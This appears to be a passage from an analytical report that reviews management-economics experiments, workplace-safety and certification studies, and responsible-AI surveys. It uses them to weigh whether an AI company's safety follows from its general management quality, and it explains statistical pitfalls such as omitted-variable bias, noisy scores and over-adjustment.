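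If management practices strengthened one another, as mental abilities do in the mutualism theory of intelligence, better incentives should eventually have improved monitoring too. But the initial improvement in incentives was so small that the survey could easily have missed any effect on monitoring. Bloom and colleagues leave open whether their 16 practices correlate because of a common cause or because each practice is more useful alongside the others.

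### Is good management the same everywhere?

A general score makes most sense if the same practices are good for every firm. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, compare two models of how management affects a firm's revenue. Both start from

revenue = *A* × *K*ᵃ × *L*ᵇ × *G*(*M*)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labor, *M* is the level of management and *A* covers other influences on revenue, such as efficiency and demand. The models differ only in the function *G*.

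In the technology model, *G*(*M*) = *M*ᶜ, where *c* is positive. More management always raises revenue, just as a better machine would. In the design model,

*G*(*M*) = 1/(1 + *θ*|*M* − *M*\*|)

where *M*\* is the best level for the firm's circumstances and *θ* is how much it costs the firm to miss it. Here a firm can score too high for its own good. A company that promotes people by seniority gets a low score, for example, but in some workplaces seniority may be the better rule because it gives employees less reason to spend their time lobbying the boss.

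The technology model predicts that performance rises steadily with the management score, and that average scores are higher among older firms and where competition is strong, because badly managed firms tend to close. The design model predicts that performance peaks at some middle score, and that neither competition nor age affects the average. Data from more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries supported the technology model's predictions about performance and competition, and the US census survey supported its prediction about age. Subsidiaries of foreign multinationals also scored well in almost every country, which suggests that these companies can transfer their practices across countries.

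However, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen tested a weak version of the design model, which they call extremely stylized. If the best level of management is higher than most firms have reached, even the design model predicts that performance will rise with the management score across most of the range.

One finding also directly supports the design model. Industries that spend heavily on research are relatively strong in managing people, while those that rely on expensive equipment are relatively strong in monitoring and targets. Bloom and colleagues suggest that a hybrid of the two models might fit best. Under a hybrid, one firm can still be better managed than another, but a plain average of 18 practices could give the wrong weights for an AI company. The measure would probably need to give more weight to hiring and keeping good people than to running a factory floor.

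### An experiment in Indian textile mills

A profitable firm can afford better managers, so a correlation between management and performance doesn't show which causes which. The best causal evidence comes from *Does Management Matter?*, by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, which reports an experiment at 28 plants belonging to 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at both treatment and control plants and recommended changes. They then spent another four months at the treatment plants, which belonged to 11 randomly chosen firms, helping to put 38 standard practices in place.

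Many of the practices involved using information the plants already had. Before the experiment, 93% of the treatment plants recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily, and none had a standard system for analyzing the records and acting on them. An AI company that logs incidents but never analyzes them has the same weakness.

Treatment plants adopted an additional 38% of the practices, compared with 12% at the control plants, which had received only the diagnosis. Productivity at the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year. Quality defects fell by about half and annual profits rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research organization that specializes in such experiments.

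*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 follow-up of the treatment and control plants. The treatment plants had started with 25% of the practices, reached 60%, and then fallen to 46%. The control plants had fallen from 40% to 32%. Adjusted for the plants' starting points, the gap between the groups was about 20 percentage points, similar to the gap in 2011. Output per worker was an estimated 35% higher in the treated firms. Plants were more likely to drop a practice when the plant manager had changed or the directors were busy, so a firm's management quality can depend on a few people.

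The follow-up also gives some evidence on whether management is a single trait. By 2017 the treated firms had adopted better marketing practices, which the program had not covered. This fits the one-factor view, but the firms had also chosen to hire more consultants, who may have introduced those practices. With only 17 firms, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

The treated firms also copied many of the new practices to their other plants, where the consultants had not worked. So the unevenness within large firms isn't permanent, at least when a firm's leaders have seen a practice work in one place and want it elsewhere.

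### From factories to AI laboratories

None of the 18 practices in the World Management Survey is about safety. One of the 38 practices in the Indian program, keeping the factory floor tidy, was meant partly to prevent accidents, but the results J-PAL reports are about quality, output and profits.

The omission of strategy may matter even more. Bloom and colleagues left it out because they were not confident they could judge which strategic choices are better on average. Some of the most important safety decisions at an AI company are strategic. For example, a company that sets excellent targets and meets them all could still choose to release a profitable model after a worrying test result instead of delaying it.

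There is some evidence that the basic measure would work outside factories. Researchers have adapted it for hospitals, schools, shops and university departments, and have found that management varies widely in each. In the US census data, the link between management and productivity was stronger in industries that do a lot of research or patenting. Bloom and colleagues suggest that rigorous management may therefore matter as much in research laboratories as in production plants. This is still a guess, because they surveyed factories in high-tech industries, not laboratories.

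Researchers have concentrated on manufacturing because it is easy to compare across countries. In *The International Empirics of Management*, Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues explain that making a shirt varies less between countries than producing a consultant's report. Training an AI model is probably more like producing the report. They used versions of the census questionnaire in 14 countries and found in every one that firms with more structured management performed better. They acknowledge that multiple-choice questions capture which formal structures a firm has but not how well it uses them. Scores based on AI companies' published safety policies have the same weakness.

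Interviews would avoid some of that, but they could not be blind for frontier developers. The original interviewers knew nothing about a mid-sized manufacturer's performance, while anyone qualified to interview a manager at OpenAI would already have an opinion of the company. Researchers would also have to decide whether to score Google DeepMind or its parent company, which is very large and has many other businesses, so its score might not describe Google DeepMind well. Anthropic and OpenAI would be easier to score as single firms.

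Noise is a more manageable problem. If half of the variation in scores from a single interview is noise, averaging four interviews with different managers would reduce noise to about a fifth of the variation in the averaged scores, provided that the interviews' errors were independent. Bloom and colleagues put the cost of an interview at about $400, so four interviews at each of a dozen frontier developers would cost less than $20,000, although the companies would have to agree to take part.

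## Whether better-managed organizations are safer

Economists' surveys and experiments on management recorded output, defects and profits, but not accidents. A few other studies directly compare management with safety. They cover factories and small firms, where safety means protecting workers from injury rather than protecting the public from a product. These studies are useful because researchers can count injuries, while few such outcome measures exist for AI companies.

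### Three ways management could matter

Suppose that a firm's safety depends on its general management quality, *M*, and on the effort it directs at safety, *E*, which includes money, staff time and the attention of senior people:

safety = *a* + *bM* + *cE* + *dME*

If *b* is large, good management by itself makes a firm safer. A firm that learns to set targets and fix problems will have fewer accidents, even if nobody there was thinking about accidents. The one-factor view depends on something like this being true.

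If *d* is positive, good management makes safety effort more effective. Economists call this complementarity, meaning that more of either one makes the other more valuable. Suppose *M* and *E* both run from 0 to 1, *b* is 0, *c* is 1 and *d* is 3. Full effort then adds one point of safety at the worst-managed firm and four points at the best-managed one, but a firm that makes no effort gets no safety from good management.

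Alternatively, *b* and *d* may both be close to zero, so that management improves only what managers aim it at, which is close to the separable view. A firm could then become excellent at delivering on time without becoming any safer. Targets and monitoring might still prevent accidents when managers apply them to accidents, but that counts as effort directed at safety.

A correlation between management and safety can't distinguish direct causation from complementarity. If every firm makes about the same effort, well-managed firms will be safer in both cases. The correlation could also appear when *b* and *d* are zero, if well-managed firms happen to put more effort into safety. The best evidence therefore comes from studies in which someone changed either management or safety effort and measured the effect.

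### Injuries at British manufacturers

Even the correlation is less clear than one might expect. Turner, Barling and colleagues studied 49 single-site manufacturing companies in the United Kingdom, each with between 63 and 900 employees, in *Human Resource Management Practices and Organizational Injury Rates* (2021). A research team visited each company, interviewed about three managers for around three hours in total, toured the factory, talked to workers and read documents such as training schedules.

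Turner and colleagues scored how carefully each company selected its employees, how much it trained them, how sophisticated its performance appraisals were and how its pay compared with similar employers'. They also scored empowerment, meaning how much responsibility shop-floor workers had for things like routine maintenance, quality problems and when to take breaks. They then obtained each company's injury count for the next two years from the national safety regulator. There were 252 injuries in all, none fatal.

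Of the five practices, only empowerment predicted fewer injuries after adjustment for company size, industry risk and the other four practices. One extra point on the four-point empowerment scale was associated with a 54% lower injury rate, and a difference of one standard deviation (0.68 points) with a rate about 41% lower.

This is a large effect from a small sample. Before the adjustments, the correlation between empowerment and the injury rate was only −0.14 in the first year and −0.22 in the second. Neither was statistically significant, since with 49 companies a correlation has to reach about 0.28. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few companies to detect benefits from training or appraisal, and that an unmeasured factor, such as a climate of trust, could lead to both empowerment and fewer injuries. However, they cite earlier studies of Spanish companies and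 Canadian care facilities that found a similar link.

In the published results, careful selection and high pay were both associated with *more* injuries after adjustment. Both coefficients are more than twice their standard errors, which would normally make them statistically significant, but Turner and colleagues report that only empowerment was significant.

The five practices did not look much like a single trait. Selection, training and appraisal correlated with one another at between 0.31 and 0.58, and pay correlated with empowerment at 0.45, but the six correlations between those two groups averaged only 0.09. The researchers rated selection, training and appraisal themselves, but took the scores for pay and empowerment directly from interviewees' answers. The shared scoring method within each group may therefore explain part of the clustering, as it did for AI safety benchmarks graded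 by the same kind of model.

Some practices that count as good management may even be dangerous. Tying pay and promotion to performance raises a plant's score on the US census survey of management, but Turner and colleagues cite a study of 86 manufacturers in which performance-based pay was associated with higher injury rates, perhaps because people paid for output take more risks to produce it. Empowerment isn't one of the four areas that the World Management Survey scores, so a factory could do very well on that survey and still give its workers no say in when a machine needs repair.

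So the British data give some support to direct causation, since empowerment is a general practice and not a safety program. But they support it only for empowerment, not for management as a whole. Averaging the five scores into a single measure of management would probably have hidden the effect.

### Improving management and watching safety

A more direct test is to improve management without asking for more safety. Nike came close to this when it taught lean manufacturing to its clothing suppliers. In lean manufacturing, which is based on Toyota's methods, factories hold less stock, standardize tasks, and have workers check quality and signal problems as they arise. Managers from the suppliers spent eight weeks at a training center in Sri Lanka and then reorganized their production lines, which Nike inspected and certified.

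*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) used Nike's own audits to follow more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries from 2009 to 2013. One audit covered labor standards, mainly wages and working hours, and another covered health, safety and the environment. Each audit produced a grade from A to D, which the study converted to a number from 4 to 1. About a fifth of the factories adopted lean manufacturing during the period.

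Adopters had better grades than other factories on both audits, but they might have been better factories all along. Nike had invited large suppliers with which it had long relationships and whose leaders seemed committed. Distelhorst and colleagues therefore estimated

gradeᵢₜ = *η*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *α* × leanᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

where *i* is the factory and *t* is the half-year. The term *η* absorbs anything about a factory that stays the same, including how competent its managers were before the program. The term *δ* absorbs changes that affect all factories at once, and *ε* is whatever remains. What is left for *α* is how much a factory's grade changed after it adopted lean, compared with the change over the same period at factories that had not adopted it.

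| | Labor standards | Health, safety and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters' lead over other factories, fiscal year 2014 | 0.51 grades | 0.43 grades |
| Estimated effect of adopting lean on any line | 0.29 grades | 0.08 grades |
| Estimated effect of converting every line | 0.57 grades | 0.08 grades |
| Estimated change in the chance of an A or B | +15 points | +10 points |

All three estimated effects of lean manufacturing on labor standards were statistically significant, but none of its estimated effects on health and safety were. Adopters had better safety grades than other factories in 2014, but the estimated effect of adopting lean was less than a fifth of that lead. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the estimate covers the whole period. Still, most of the lead looks like a selection effect, meaning that safer factories were more likely to adopt lean, so the 2014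 grades alone would probably exaggerate how much lean improves safety.

Distelhorst and colleagues considered two ways in which lean might raise standards. First, better systems could make it cheaper to comply with technical rules. For instance, a factory that controls its inventory is less likely to block an emergency exit with boxes. This is almost exactly the mechanism that the one-factor view relies on, and it predicts the largest gains in health and safety. Second, lean depends on skilled and motivated workers, so managers might treat workers better to keep them. This predicts gains mainly in wages and hours, which is where they occurred.

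The results therefore favor the idea that management improves only what it is aimed at. But labor standards improved even though Nike's program did not teach suppliers about them either. Better management can evidently improve things that nobody targeted, if managers have their own reasons to do so. The program's certification did require factories to track safety figures and keep workstations orderly, which makes the small effect on safety more surprising.

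The small effect is hard to interpret, however. About 96% of the health and safety audits resulted in a B or a C, and a factory got the same grade in 84% of consecutive audits, so a factory could have removed many hazards without moving up a grade. The data are consistent with a true effect of up to about 0.2 grades. When the outcome is the chance of an A or B, the estimates of 15 percentage points for labor and 10 for safety are too close to show a clear difference. Lean may also have introduced new hazards that offset its benefits, as an earlier field study of a Chinese footwear factory suggested.

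### Pushing on safety directly

The opposite experiment is to try to improve safety without trying to change management. Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues (2026) did this in *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms in Chile, which averaged 14 workers. The firms belonged to a nonprofit that insures workers against accidents and advises employers on preventing them. An expert from the nonprofit had recently visited each firm and sent its owner or chief executive a long, legalistic prevention plan.

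The researchers randomly chose about 5,000 of the firms and mailed each a letter and 20 pamphlets. The letter described safety as a joint effort and asked the manager to hand out the pamphlets. The pamphlets told workers that a prevention plan existed, named up to three of the firm's main risks, and explained where to get advice and training.

This modest intervention appears to have worked. Firms had previously averaged 0.048 accidents per worker per year. Over the following 6 to 15 months, the rate was 0.006 to 0.008 lower in firms that received the pamphlets than in the others, a reduction of 12.5% to 16.7% of the earlier rate. Workdays lost per accident fell by about 10%. Treated firms also took more safety courses, especially on the risks named in the pamphlets, and Brahm and colleagues estimate that this extra training explains nearly half of the fall in accidents. The effect is impressive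 given that, in a follow-up survey of treated firms, only 37% reported handing out the pamphlets.

A push aimed at safety made these firms safer, although nobody had reformed their general management. For at least some of them, then, extra effort must improve safety at their existing level of management. (In the equation, *c* + *dM* is above zero for those firms, though *c* alone need not be.) That is a problem for any strong form of the one-factor view, in which a firm's safety can't change much until the whole organization does.

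Brahm and colleagues also looked for the kinds of firm in which the pamphlets worked best, which is where complementarity would show up. Over 12 months, the reduction in accidents was:

- 0.009 per worker in firms with few workers per supervisor, but 0.001 in firms with many;
- 0.015 in firms with low staff turnover, but none in firms with high turnover;
- 0.013 in firms with few local competitors, but none in firms with many.

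The pamphlets also worked best in firms that already had some safety practices but could still improve. For example, they reduced accidents where workers wore protective equipment but it was poor. Firms with bad safety records did not respond, perhaps because they would have had to fix many expensive problems first. Firms that already took every safety measure had little left to gain.

Supervision and turnover are related to how well a firm is run, so these patterns suggest that management and safety effort are complements. But they are weak evidence. Brahm and colleagues did not measure management quality, and they did not assign supervisors or turnover at random, so firms with low turnover may differ in other ways. They call this part of their analysis exploratory.

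They did randomize one possible complement, which was what the manager knew about safety. About 8,000 managers, some of whom also got the pamphlets, received an email that compared the firm's accident rate with its industry's, summarized the prevention plan or described the cost of accidents. The emails did nothing by themselves. But the pamphlets reduced accidents only in firms where the manager had also been sent an email, and over 12 months the extra reduction was 0.012 accidents per worker, or a quarter of the earlier rate. (The article's text describes the interaction as two to three times the earlier rate, but the figures in its table imply about 0.2 to 0.3 times.)

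Even a quarter is hard to believe, because managers opened only about 24% of the emails. If an unopened email has no effect, the opened ones must have prevented 0.012/0.24 = 0.05 accidents per worker per year, slightly more than these firms' entire previous accident rate. The true effect is probably much smaller. In any case, knowing one's own accident record is not general management quality, so this would be evidence that two kinds of safety effort reinforce each other.

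The best test of complementarity comes from Bangladesh. After a building collapse killed more than 1,100 garment workers in 2013, the government required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, but it did little to enforce the rule. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau worked with a group of 29 clothing companies that had agreed to enforce it on their suppliers. She randomly assigned 41 of 84 factories to immediate enforcement and 43 to wait. At each factory in the first group, the buyers trained four committee members for two days, approved a plan of action and monitored the committee closely for six months. Factories that repeatedly failed to show progress risked losing all 29 companies as customers.

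All but one of the factories started with a committee on paper, but in 10% of them it had never met, and in another 16% it had met only once. Enforcement raised an index of compliance with the law by 0.22 standard deviations. The committees met more often and inspected more hazards. An index of safety conditions and awareness rose by about 0.15 standard deviations, mainly because factories did better on a checklist that an independent assessor completed on the factory floor. Labor productivity did not fall. These average effects are small, but they come from a randomized comparison and direct observation of factory conditions.

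Boudreau had planned in advance to compare factories with above-median and below-median management practices. Compliance and safety gains were much larger at the better-managed factories. The worse-managed ones did not improve, and their workers' job satisfaction fell. In the equation, *E* rose in both groups, but safety rose only where *M* was high, as a positive *d* predicts.

In this experiment, an outside authority required a single control, which did little at the worse-managed factories, as the one-factor view predicts. But the experiment does not rule out the separable view, because the buyers put the same pressure on every factory without making them all devote the same resources to their committees. With more money and authority, the committees might have worked at the worse-managed factories too. The committees also failed to speed up building repairs, many of which were expensive,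 so good committees apparently cannot substitute for money, at least over a few months.

The comparison has other limits. Boudreau randomized enforcement, not management, and she notes that the better-managed factories differed from the rest in other ways. For example, they might have been richer. Only 80 factories stayed in the study, so the better-managed and worse-managed groups had about 40 each, and each group was split between factories under enforcement and factories still waiting for it. A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, factories still complied better with the law, but their lead in safety was no longer statistically significant. Finally, four items on the safety checklist overlap with the practices that consultants introduced at the Indian textile mills, so good management and safe conditions are partly the same thing.

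Boudreau's results also depend on which outcome is measured. Visits to the factories' medical clinics fell by about 15% under enforcement, although she could measure this at only 62 factories and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Officially recorded injuries rose by an estimated 25%, which was not significant either. The rise came entirely from minor injuries, most likely because active committees encouraged workers to report them. Across factories, scores on the safety checklist had almost no correlation (0.02) with recorded injury rates. This makes the British result harder to interpret, because it depends on injuries that a regulator recorded. If empowered workers report more of their injuries, the benefit of empowerment could be larger than Turner and colleagues estimated.

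Boudreau's result is hard to reconcile with the result from Nike's suppliers. Those factories were already making some effort on safety, since Nike audited them for it. If management and effort are complements, better management should have made that effort more productive, and safety grades should have risen by more than 0.08. The grades may have been too coarse to show an improvement. The two studies may also concern different parts of management. Lean training mostly reorganized production lines, while Boudreau suspects that the worse factories lack the ability to build working relationships in which managers and workers trust each other to keep informal promises.

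The other studies give this idea some support. Empowerment was the only practice that predicted fewer injuries in Britain, and the Chilean pamphlets worked best where workers stayed long enough to know their managers and had a supervisor nearby. None of these studies randomized trust, so they don't prove that it is the missing factor. But if it is, the most important part of management for safety is whether people in junior positions will report a problem and expect someone to act on it. An AI company could score well on targets, monitoring and promotions and still have employees who don't.

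## Why surveys taken at one moment cannot settle it

The most informative factory studies measured safety after someone changed either management or safety effort. There seem to be no comparable experiments on AI safety controls. Most of the evidence on firms that use AI comes from surveys that question each firm once, and these surveys can produce badly wrong estimates of the size of an effect even if everyone answers honestly.

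### How a weak control can look like a strong one

Suppose that, across a large number of firms,

safety = 0.1 × control + 0.5 × management + other influences

Safety, management and the control each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Management and the control correlate at 0.6, and the other influences on safety are unrelated to both. Management affects safety five times as much as the control does.

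An analyst with no data on management compares firms that differ by one standard deviation on the control. The control makes the firms with the stronger control 0.1 safer. But those firms are also better managed, by 0.6 standard deviations on average, which makes them safer by another 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. She estimates the control's effect at 0.4, four times its true size. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

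The obvious remedy is to measure management and hold it constant. A perfect measure would bring the estimate back to 0.1. But about 25% of the variation in firms' scores was noise even in the original World Management Survey, with its carefully designed interviews. With a score that noisy, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The control and safety correlate at 0.4, as before.
2. True management and safety correlate at 0.5 + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.56.
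3. A score that is 75% signal correlates with true management at √0.75, or about 0.87, and its correlations with everything else shrink by the same factor. It correlates with the control at 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.52, and with safety at 0.56 × 0.87 = 0.485.
4. In a regression on the control and the score, the control's estimated effect is (0.4 − 0.485 × 0.52)/(1 − 0.52²) = 0.148/0.73 = 0.20.

The estimate is still twice the true value, because firms with the same management score are not equally well managed. Those with the control tend to be better managed than their scores indicate.

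The same regression puts management's effect at 0.38 instead of 0.5, so management appears to matter about twice as much as the control when it actually matters five times as much. A control that did nothing would appear to have an effect of 0.10. Noise in management scores therefore makes the separable view look better supported than it is. If noise made up nearly half of the variation in those scores, as it may have in later interviews, the estimate for the control would be 0.28. Averaging four such interviews per firm would reduce it only to 0.18. A larger sample of firms wouldn't help, because none of this error is sampling error.

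An analyst who knows how noisy the management scores are can recover the true 0.1 by dividing the score's two correlations by 0.87 before running the regression. This works only if the errors in the management score are unrelated to the errors in the other measures. Noise in the control measure also biases the results in the opposite direction, so an analyst with poor measures of both may not know which way her estimate is wrong.

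### Shared respondents, reverse causation and over-adjustment

Errors are unlikely to be unrelated if one person answers every question about a firm. Suppose that six controls are completely unrelated across firms, but that 30% of the variation in each answer comes from how favorably the respondent sees the firm in general. Every pair of answers will then correlate at 0.3, which is enough to produce a general factor that exists only in the respondents' heads. If the same people also rated their firms' management, those ratings would correlate with the controls too, and the survey would seem to confirm the one-factor view. (Experts who grade AI companies may introduce a similar bias.)

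Some direct evidence suggests that survey answers depend on who gives them. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives that spring. Only 18% of chief executives reported strong controls for AI fairness and bias at their companies, compared with an average of 33% among senior executives. Similarly, 14% of chief executives believed that their AI systems complied with regulations, compared with 29% of other senior executives. Chief executives probably don't work for worse companies than finance or technology chiefs do, so most of the gap must come from differences between respondents.

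Reverse causation can also distort a survey's results. If a control halves accidents, but only firms with twice the usual accident rate adopt it, those firms end up with the same rate as everyone else, and the control will seem to make no difference in a survey taken afterward. A useless program can also seem to raise profits if only profitable firms can afford it.

Holding more variables constant can make the estimate worse if one of them is part of how the cause works, a mistake called over-adjustment. Suppose the numbers in the earlier example are swapped, so that the control has an effect of 0.5 and management has a direct effect of only 0.1. Suppose also that good management leads firms to adopt the control, with each standard deviation of management raising the control by 0.6. Improving management by one standard deviation then improves safety by 0.1 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.4. But a regression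 that includes both variables gives management an effect of only 0.1, because it holds constant the control, through which management has most of its effect.

The analyst can't tell from the survey whether she has made it. If customers' contracts had produced the correlation between management and the control, as with the hospital suppliers, the data would look the same, and 0.1 would be the right answer. To choose between 0.1 and 0.4, she needs to know why well-managed firms have the control, and a survey taken at one moment rarely shows that.

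### The hard case of safety certificates

Researchers have met most of these problems in studying OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard that took effect in 1999 and has since been replaced by ISO 45001. A certificate shows that a workplace has certain procedures in place, not that it has few accidents. Published AI safety frameworks have a similar limitation, but researchers can compare certificates with injury counts.

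Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found that the workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect.

The study estimated the effect of certification using propensity score matching, which pairs certified workplaces with uncertified ones that looked about equally likely to get a certificate. It then compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups. Certification reduced cases of injury and illness by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

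Like the study of Nike's suppliers, this design controls for differences in management that stay constant, but not for those that develop at the time of certification. If a new plant manager reorganizes the whole factory and gets it certified in the process, the method counts the effects of all her changes as effects of certification. BSI, which published the standard and certifies companies, nevertheless describes the research as conclusive proof, but Bureau Veritas, another certifier, tells its readers that certification attracts safer organizations.

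A Danish study found that workplaces that adopted certified safety systems were already safer than others, but did not find that certification made them safer. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used national registers to compare 805 workplaces that adopted these systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. The adopters had 14% fewer severe accidents two years before certification and 15% fewer three years after it. A survey of the same workplaces taken only after certification would have found the 15% gap, and readers could easily have attributed all of it to certification.

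The early gap could mean that safer workplaces choose to certify, or that workplaces become safer while they prepare for the audit. Dyreborg and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Selection seems the likelier explanation for most of the gap, because preparation would have to have improved safety at least two years before certification.

The Spanish evidence comes from a government survey taken at one moment, in which managers at 5,147 firms reported their accidents over the previous two years. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) found that certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at other firms, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fatal accident rate was about 13 times as high at certified firms as at other firms. This difference was significant, but deaths were so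 rare that a few at small firms could account for it.

Across 51 industries, those with a larger share of certified firms tended to have higher rates of minor accidents (a correlation of 0.63), because dangerous industries certify more. Within the building industry, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 at uncertified firms. But the certified builders were also larger, and larger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee.

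Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues estimated the link between certification and minor accidents at −0.023 standard deviations with no controls, −0.035 after controlling for broad sector, and −0.028 after also controlling for size. The estimate changed because leaving out sector had hidden part of the link, while leaving out size had exaggerated it. The final estimate was statistically significant but tiny, and the full model explained less than 5% of the variation in minor accidents.

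### Why the certification studies disagree

The three studies conflict less than they seem to. In Spain, certificates were most common in dangerous industries, while in the United States they went to workplaces that were safer than comparable ones. Both can be true if dangerous industries face more pressure to certify and the safest firms within them find certification easiest.

The Danish result is also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for its estimates of 14% and 15% each run from about 2% or 3% to about 25%. If their errors were independent, the data would be consistent with anything from a further fall of about 18% after certification to a rise of about 18%. The American estimate of 20% is only just outside that range.

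The studies also counted different things. The American figure covers all recorded injuries and illnesses, while the main Danish one covers only severe accidents. Dyreborg and colleagues also found no fall in reportable accidents overall, but certification may encourage workers to report more of them, as safety committees probably did in Bangladesh.

The studies also differed in how they identified certified firms. The American and Danish researchers used certifiers' data and a national register, while the Spanish team asked managers and checked some of their answers against outside records. In Spain, 37% of the firms were recorded as certified, including a third of those in farming and fishing, which is surprisingly high for a sample in which most firms had fewer than 50 employees. Some managers may have counted a lesser arrangement as a certificate, which would make any real link with accidents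 look weaker.

Finally, certified workplaces don't all do the same safety work. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces for *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* and found that certified ones reported more safety work on average, in both procedures and practical prevention. But a small group of certified workplaces had strong procedures and did little practical prevention. Certification would show a smaller benefit in a country or period with more workplaces like these.

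The studies suggest that safer workplaces are more likely to get certified, but it's uncertain whether certification itself makes them safer. This selection fits the one-factor view fairly well, since a well-run workplace would have fewer accidents and find an audit easier to pass. It fits the separable view just as well if the workplaces that certify are the ones that already cared about safety. None of the studies measured general management, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

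A better hint comes from ISO 9001, a quality management standard with no safety content. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite a study by Levine and Toffel of nearly 1,000 matched companies in California, some of which adopted the standard. Injury rates fell at the adopters, as the one-factor view predicts. But the effect was small, and a company that seeks a quality certificate may be improving other things at the same time.

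### What surveys of AI practice measure

Surveys of responsible AI are the main source of data on controls at firms that use AI, though the term is broader than AI safety and also covers fairness, privacy and environmental effects. *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, an early baseline, surveyed 1,000 executives in February and March 2024. Several consultancies have since run their own surveys. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, and its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covered about 500 organizations. BCG ran a survey with *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 2025, and EY (2025) repeated its own survey that summer.

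| Survey | Who answered | How it summarizes a firm's practices | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Responsible AI in the Global Context* | Senior executives at firms with revenue of about $500 million or more | Two averages, for company-wide arrangements and for specific measures | Accenture, a consultancy, funded it and employed four of the seven authors |
| McKinsey, 2026 | People responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment | A maturity score on a four-level scale, covering five areas | Advises companies on AI |
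| BCG | 1,221 respondents in 70 countries | Whether the firm's program is fully mature | Recommends its own testing tools alongside the results |
| EY, summer 2025 | 975 senior executives at firms with revenue above $1 billion | The number of measures in place, out of ten | Sells consulting and assurance |

None of these surveys separately measures how well the firm is managed. There also seems to be no published study that pairs a firm's AI safety controls with a management score from an independent source, such as the World Management Survey, which would be the most direct test of the one-factor view. An analyst using the existing surveys is therefore in the same position as the one who estimated 0.4.

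Most respondents were also describing programs they had some responsibility for, and they may not have known them well. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* gives fuller results from the summer survey. Only 12% of executives could match the right controls to all five AI risks they were shown. The figure was 11% for chief risk officers and 6% for chief executives. Executives who don't know which controls address which risks may not reliably report whether their company has those controls.

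People with a good program to describe may also be more likely to answer a survey. In *Responsible AI Management*, Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz report on a 2023 academic survey, funded by Cisco, that reached 35,000 people through one professional association and more through other groups, but drew 75 usable responses. They warn that firms with developed programs were probably overrepresented. Larger samples don't remove this problem. EY (2026) surveyed 534 senior leaders in the United States that spring and reported a margin of error of 4 percentage points. That margin accounts only for random sampling error, not for who chose to take part or how favorably they described their employers.

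### Averages that hide the question

A maturity score can't show that safety controls share one factor, because researchers can average any answers, whether or not they are related. To show a shared factor, they would need to publish the correlations among the separate controls.

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* gives firms two scores instead of one. About 72% of firms reached one of the top two levels for company-wide arrangements, such as risk policies and training, but only about 7% did for specific measures, such as testing a model for harmful behavior. This gap does not show that the two are separate capabilities, because the scores could still be perfectly correlated, just as everyone in a class might find one exam harder than another and still finish in the same order.

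Part of the gap also comes from the scoring. The questions on arrangements gave credit for partial progress, so a firm still rolling out a structured way to identify risks got 50 points out of 100 for it, while a firm still rolling out a specific measure got zero. The score for measures also covered only the risks the respondent considered relevant, so a firm that noticed few risks had fewer chances to lose points. Firms that identified more risks did score slightly lower.

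BCG's results are similarly ambiguous. The share of respondents whose organizations were implementing responsible AI rose from 52% in 2022 to 85% in 2025, but the share with fully mature programs rose only from 16% to 25%. Nearly a quarter of companies concentrated on quickly rolling out basics such as policies and training, and BCG found that testing was often underdeveloped. These results seem to favor the separable view, but they could also fit the one-factor view if every firm starts with policies and moves on to testing as it improves, with better-managed firms further along the same sequence. The one-factor view would be less plausible if many firms had excellent testing and poor policies while many others had the reverse.

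### Associations that fit both views

McKinsey found that organizations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged up to 2.6 on its maturity scale, while those without one averaged 1.8. This gap is consistent with both views. Giving someone authority over safety may build safety controls, as the separable view holds, or well-run companies may put someone in charge of everything important, including AI, as the one-factor view holds.

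The spending data seem to give the separable view more support, since organizations that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI had much higher maturity scores. But most of those organizations are probably very large, so size could explain the gap. They were also more likely to report that AI had raised their profits substantially. McKinsey concludes that such investment is "not a tax on innovation but a key enabler" of value, but companies could equally be investing more because AI is already making them money.

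EY found several such associations in its summer survey. Companies that monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report better cost savings. Those with defined principles for responsible AI had experienced 30% fewer risks. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had 4.5 of 10 correct controls on average, while those that had lost $1 million or less had 6.4. EY attributes the last result to executives' ignorance, but a company that uses AI more heavily has more to lose, and a disorganized company might have both fewer controls and larger losses. The publishers of these numbers have a commercial reason to prefer the explanation in which the client should buy more, though that doesn't make the numbers false.

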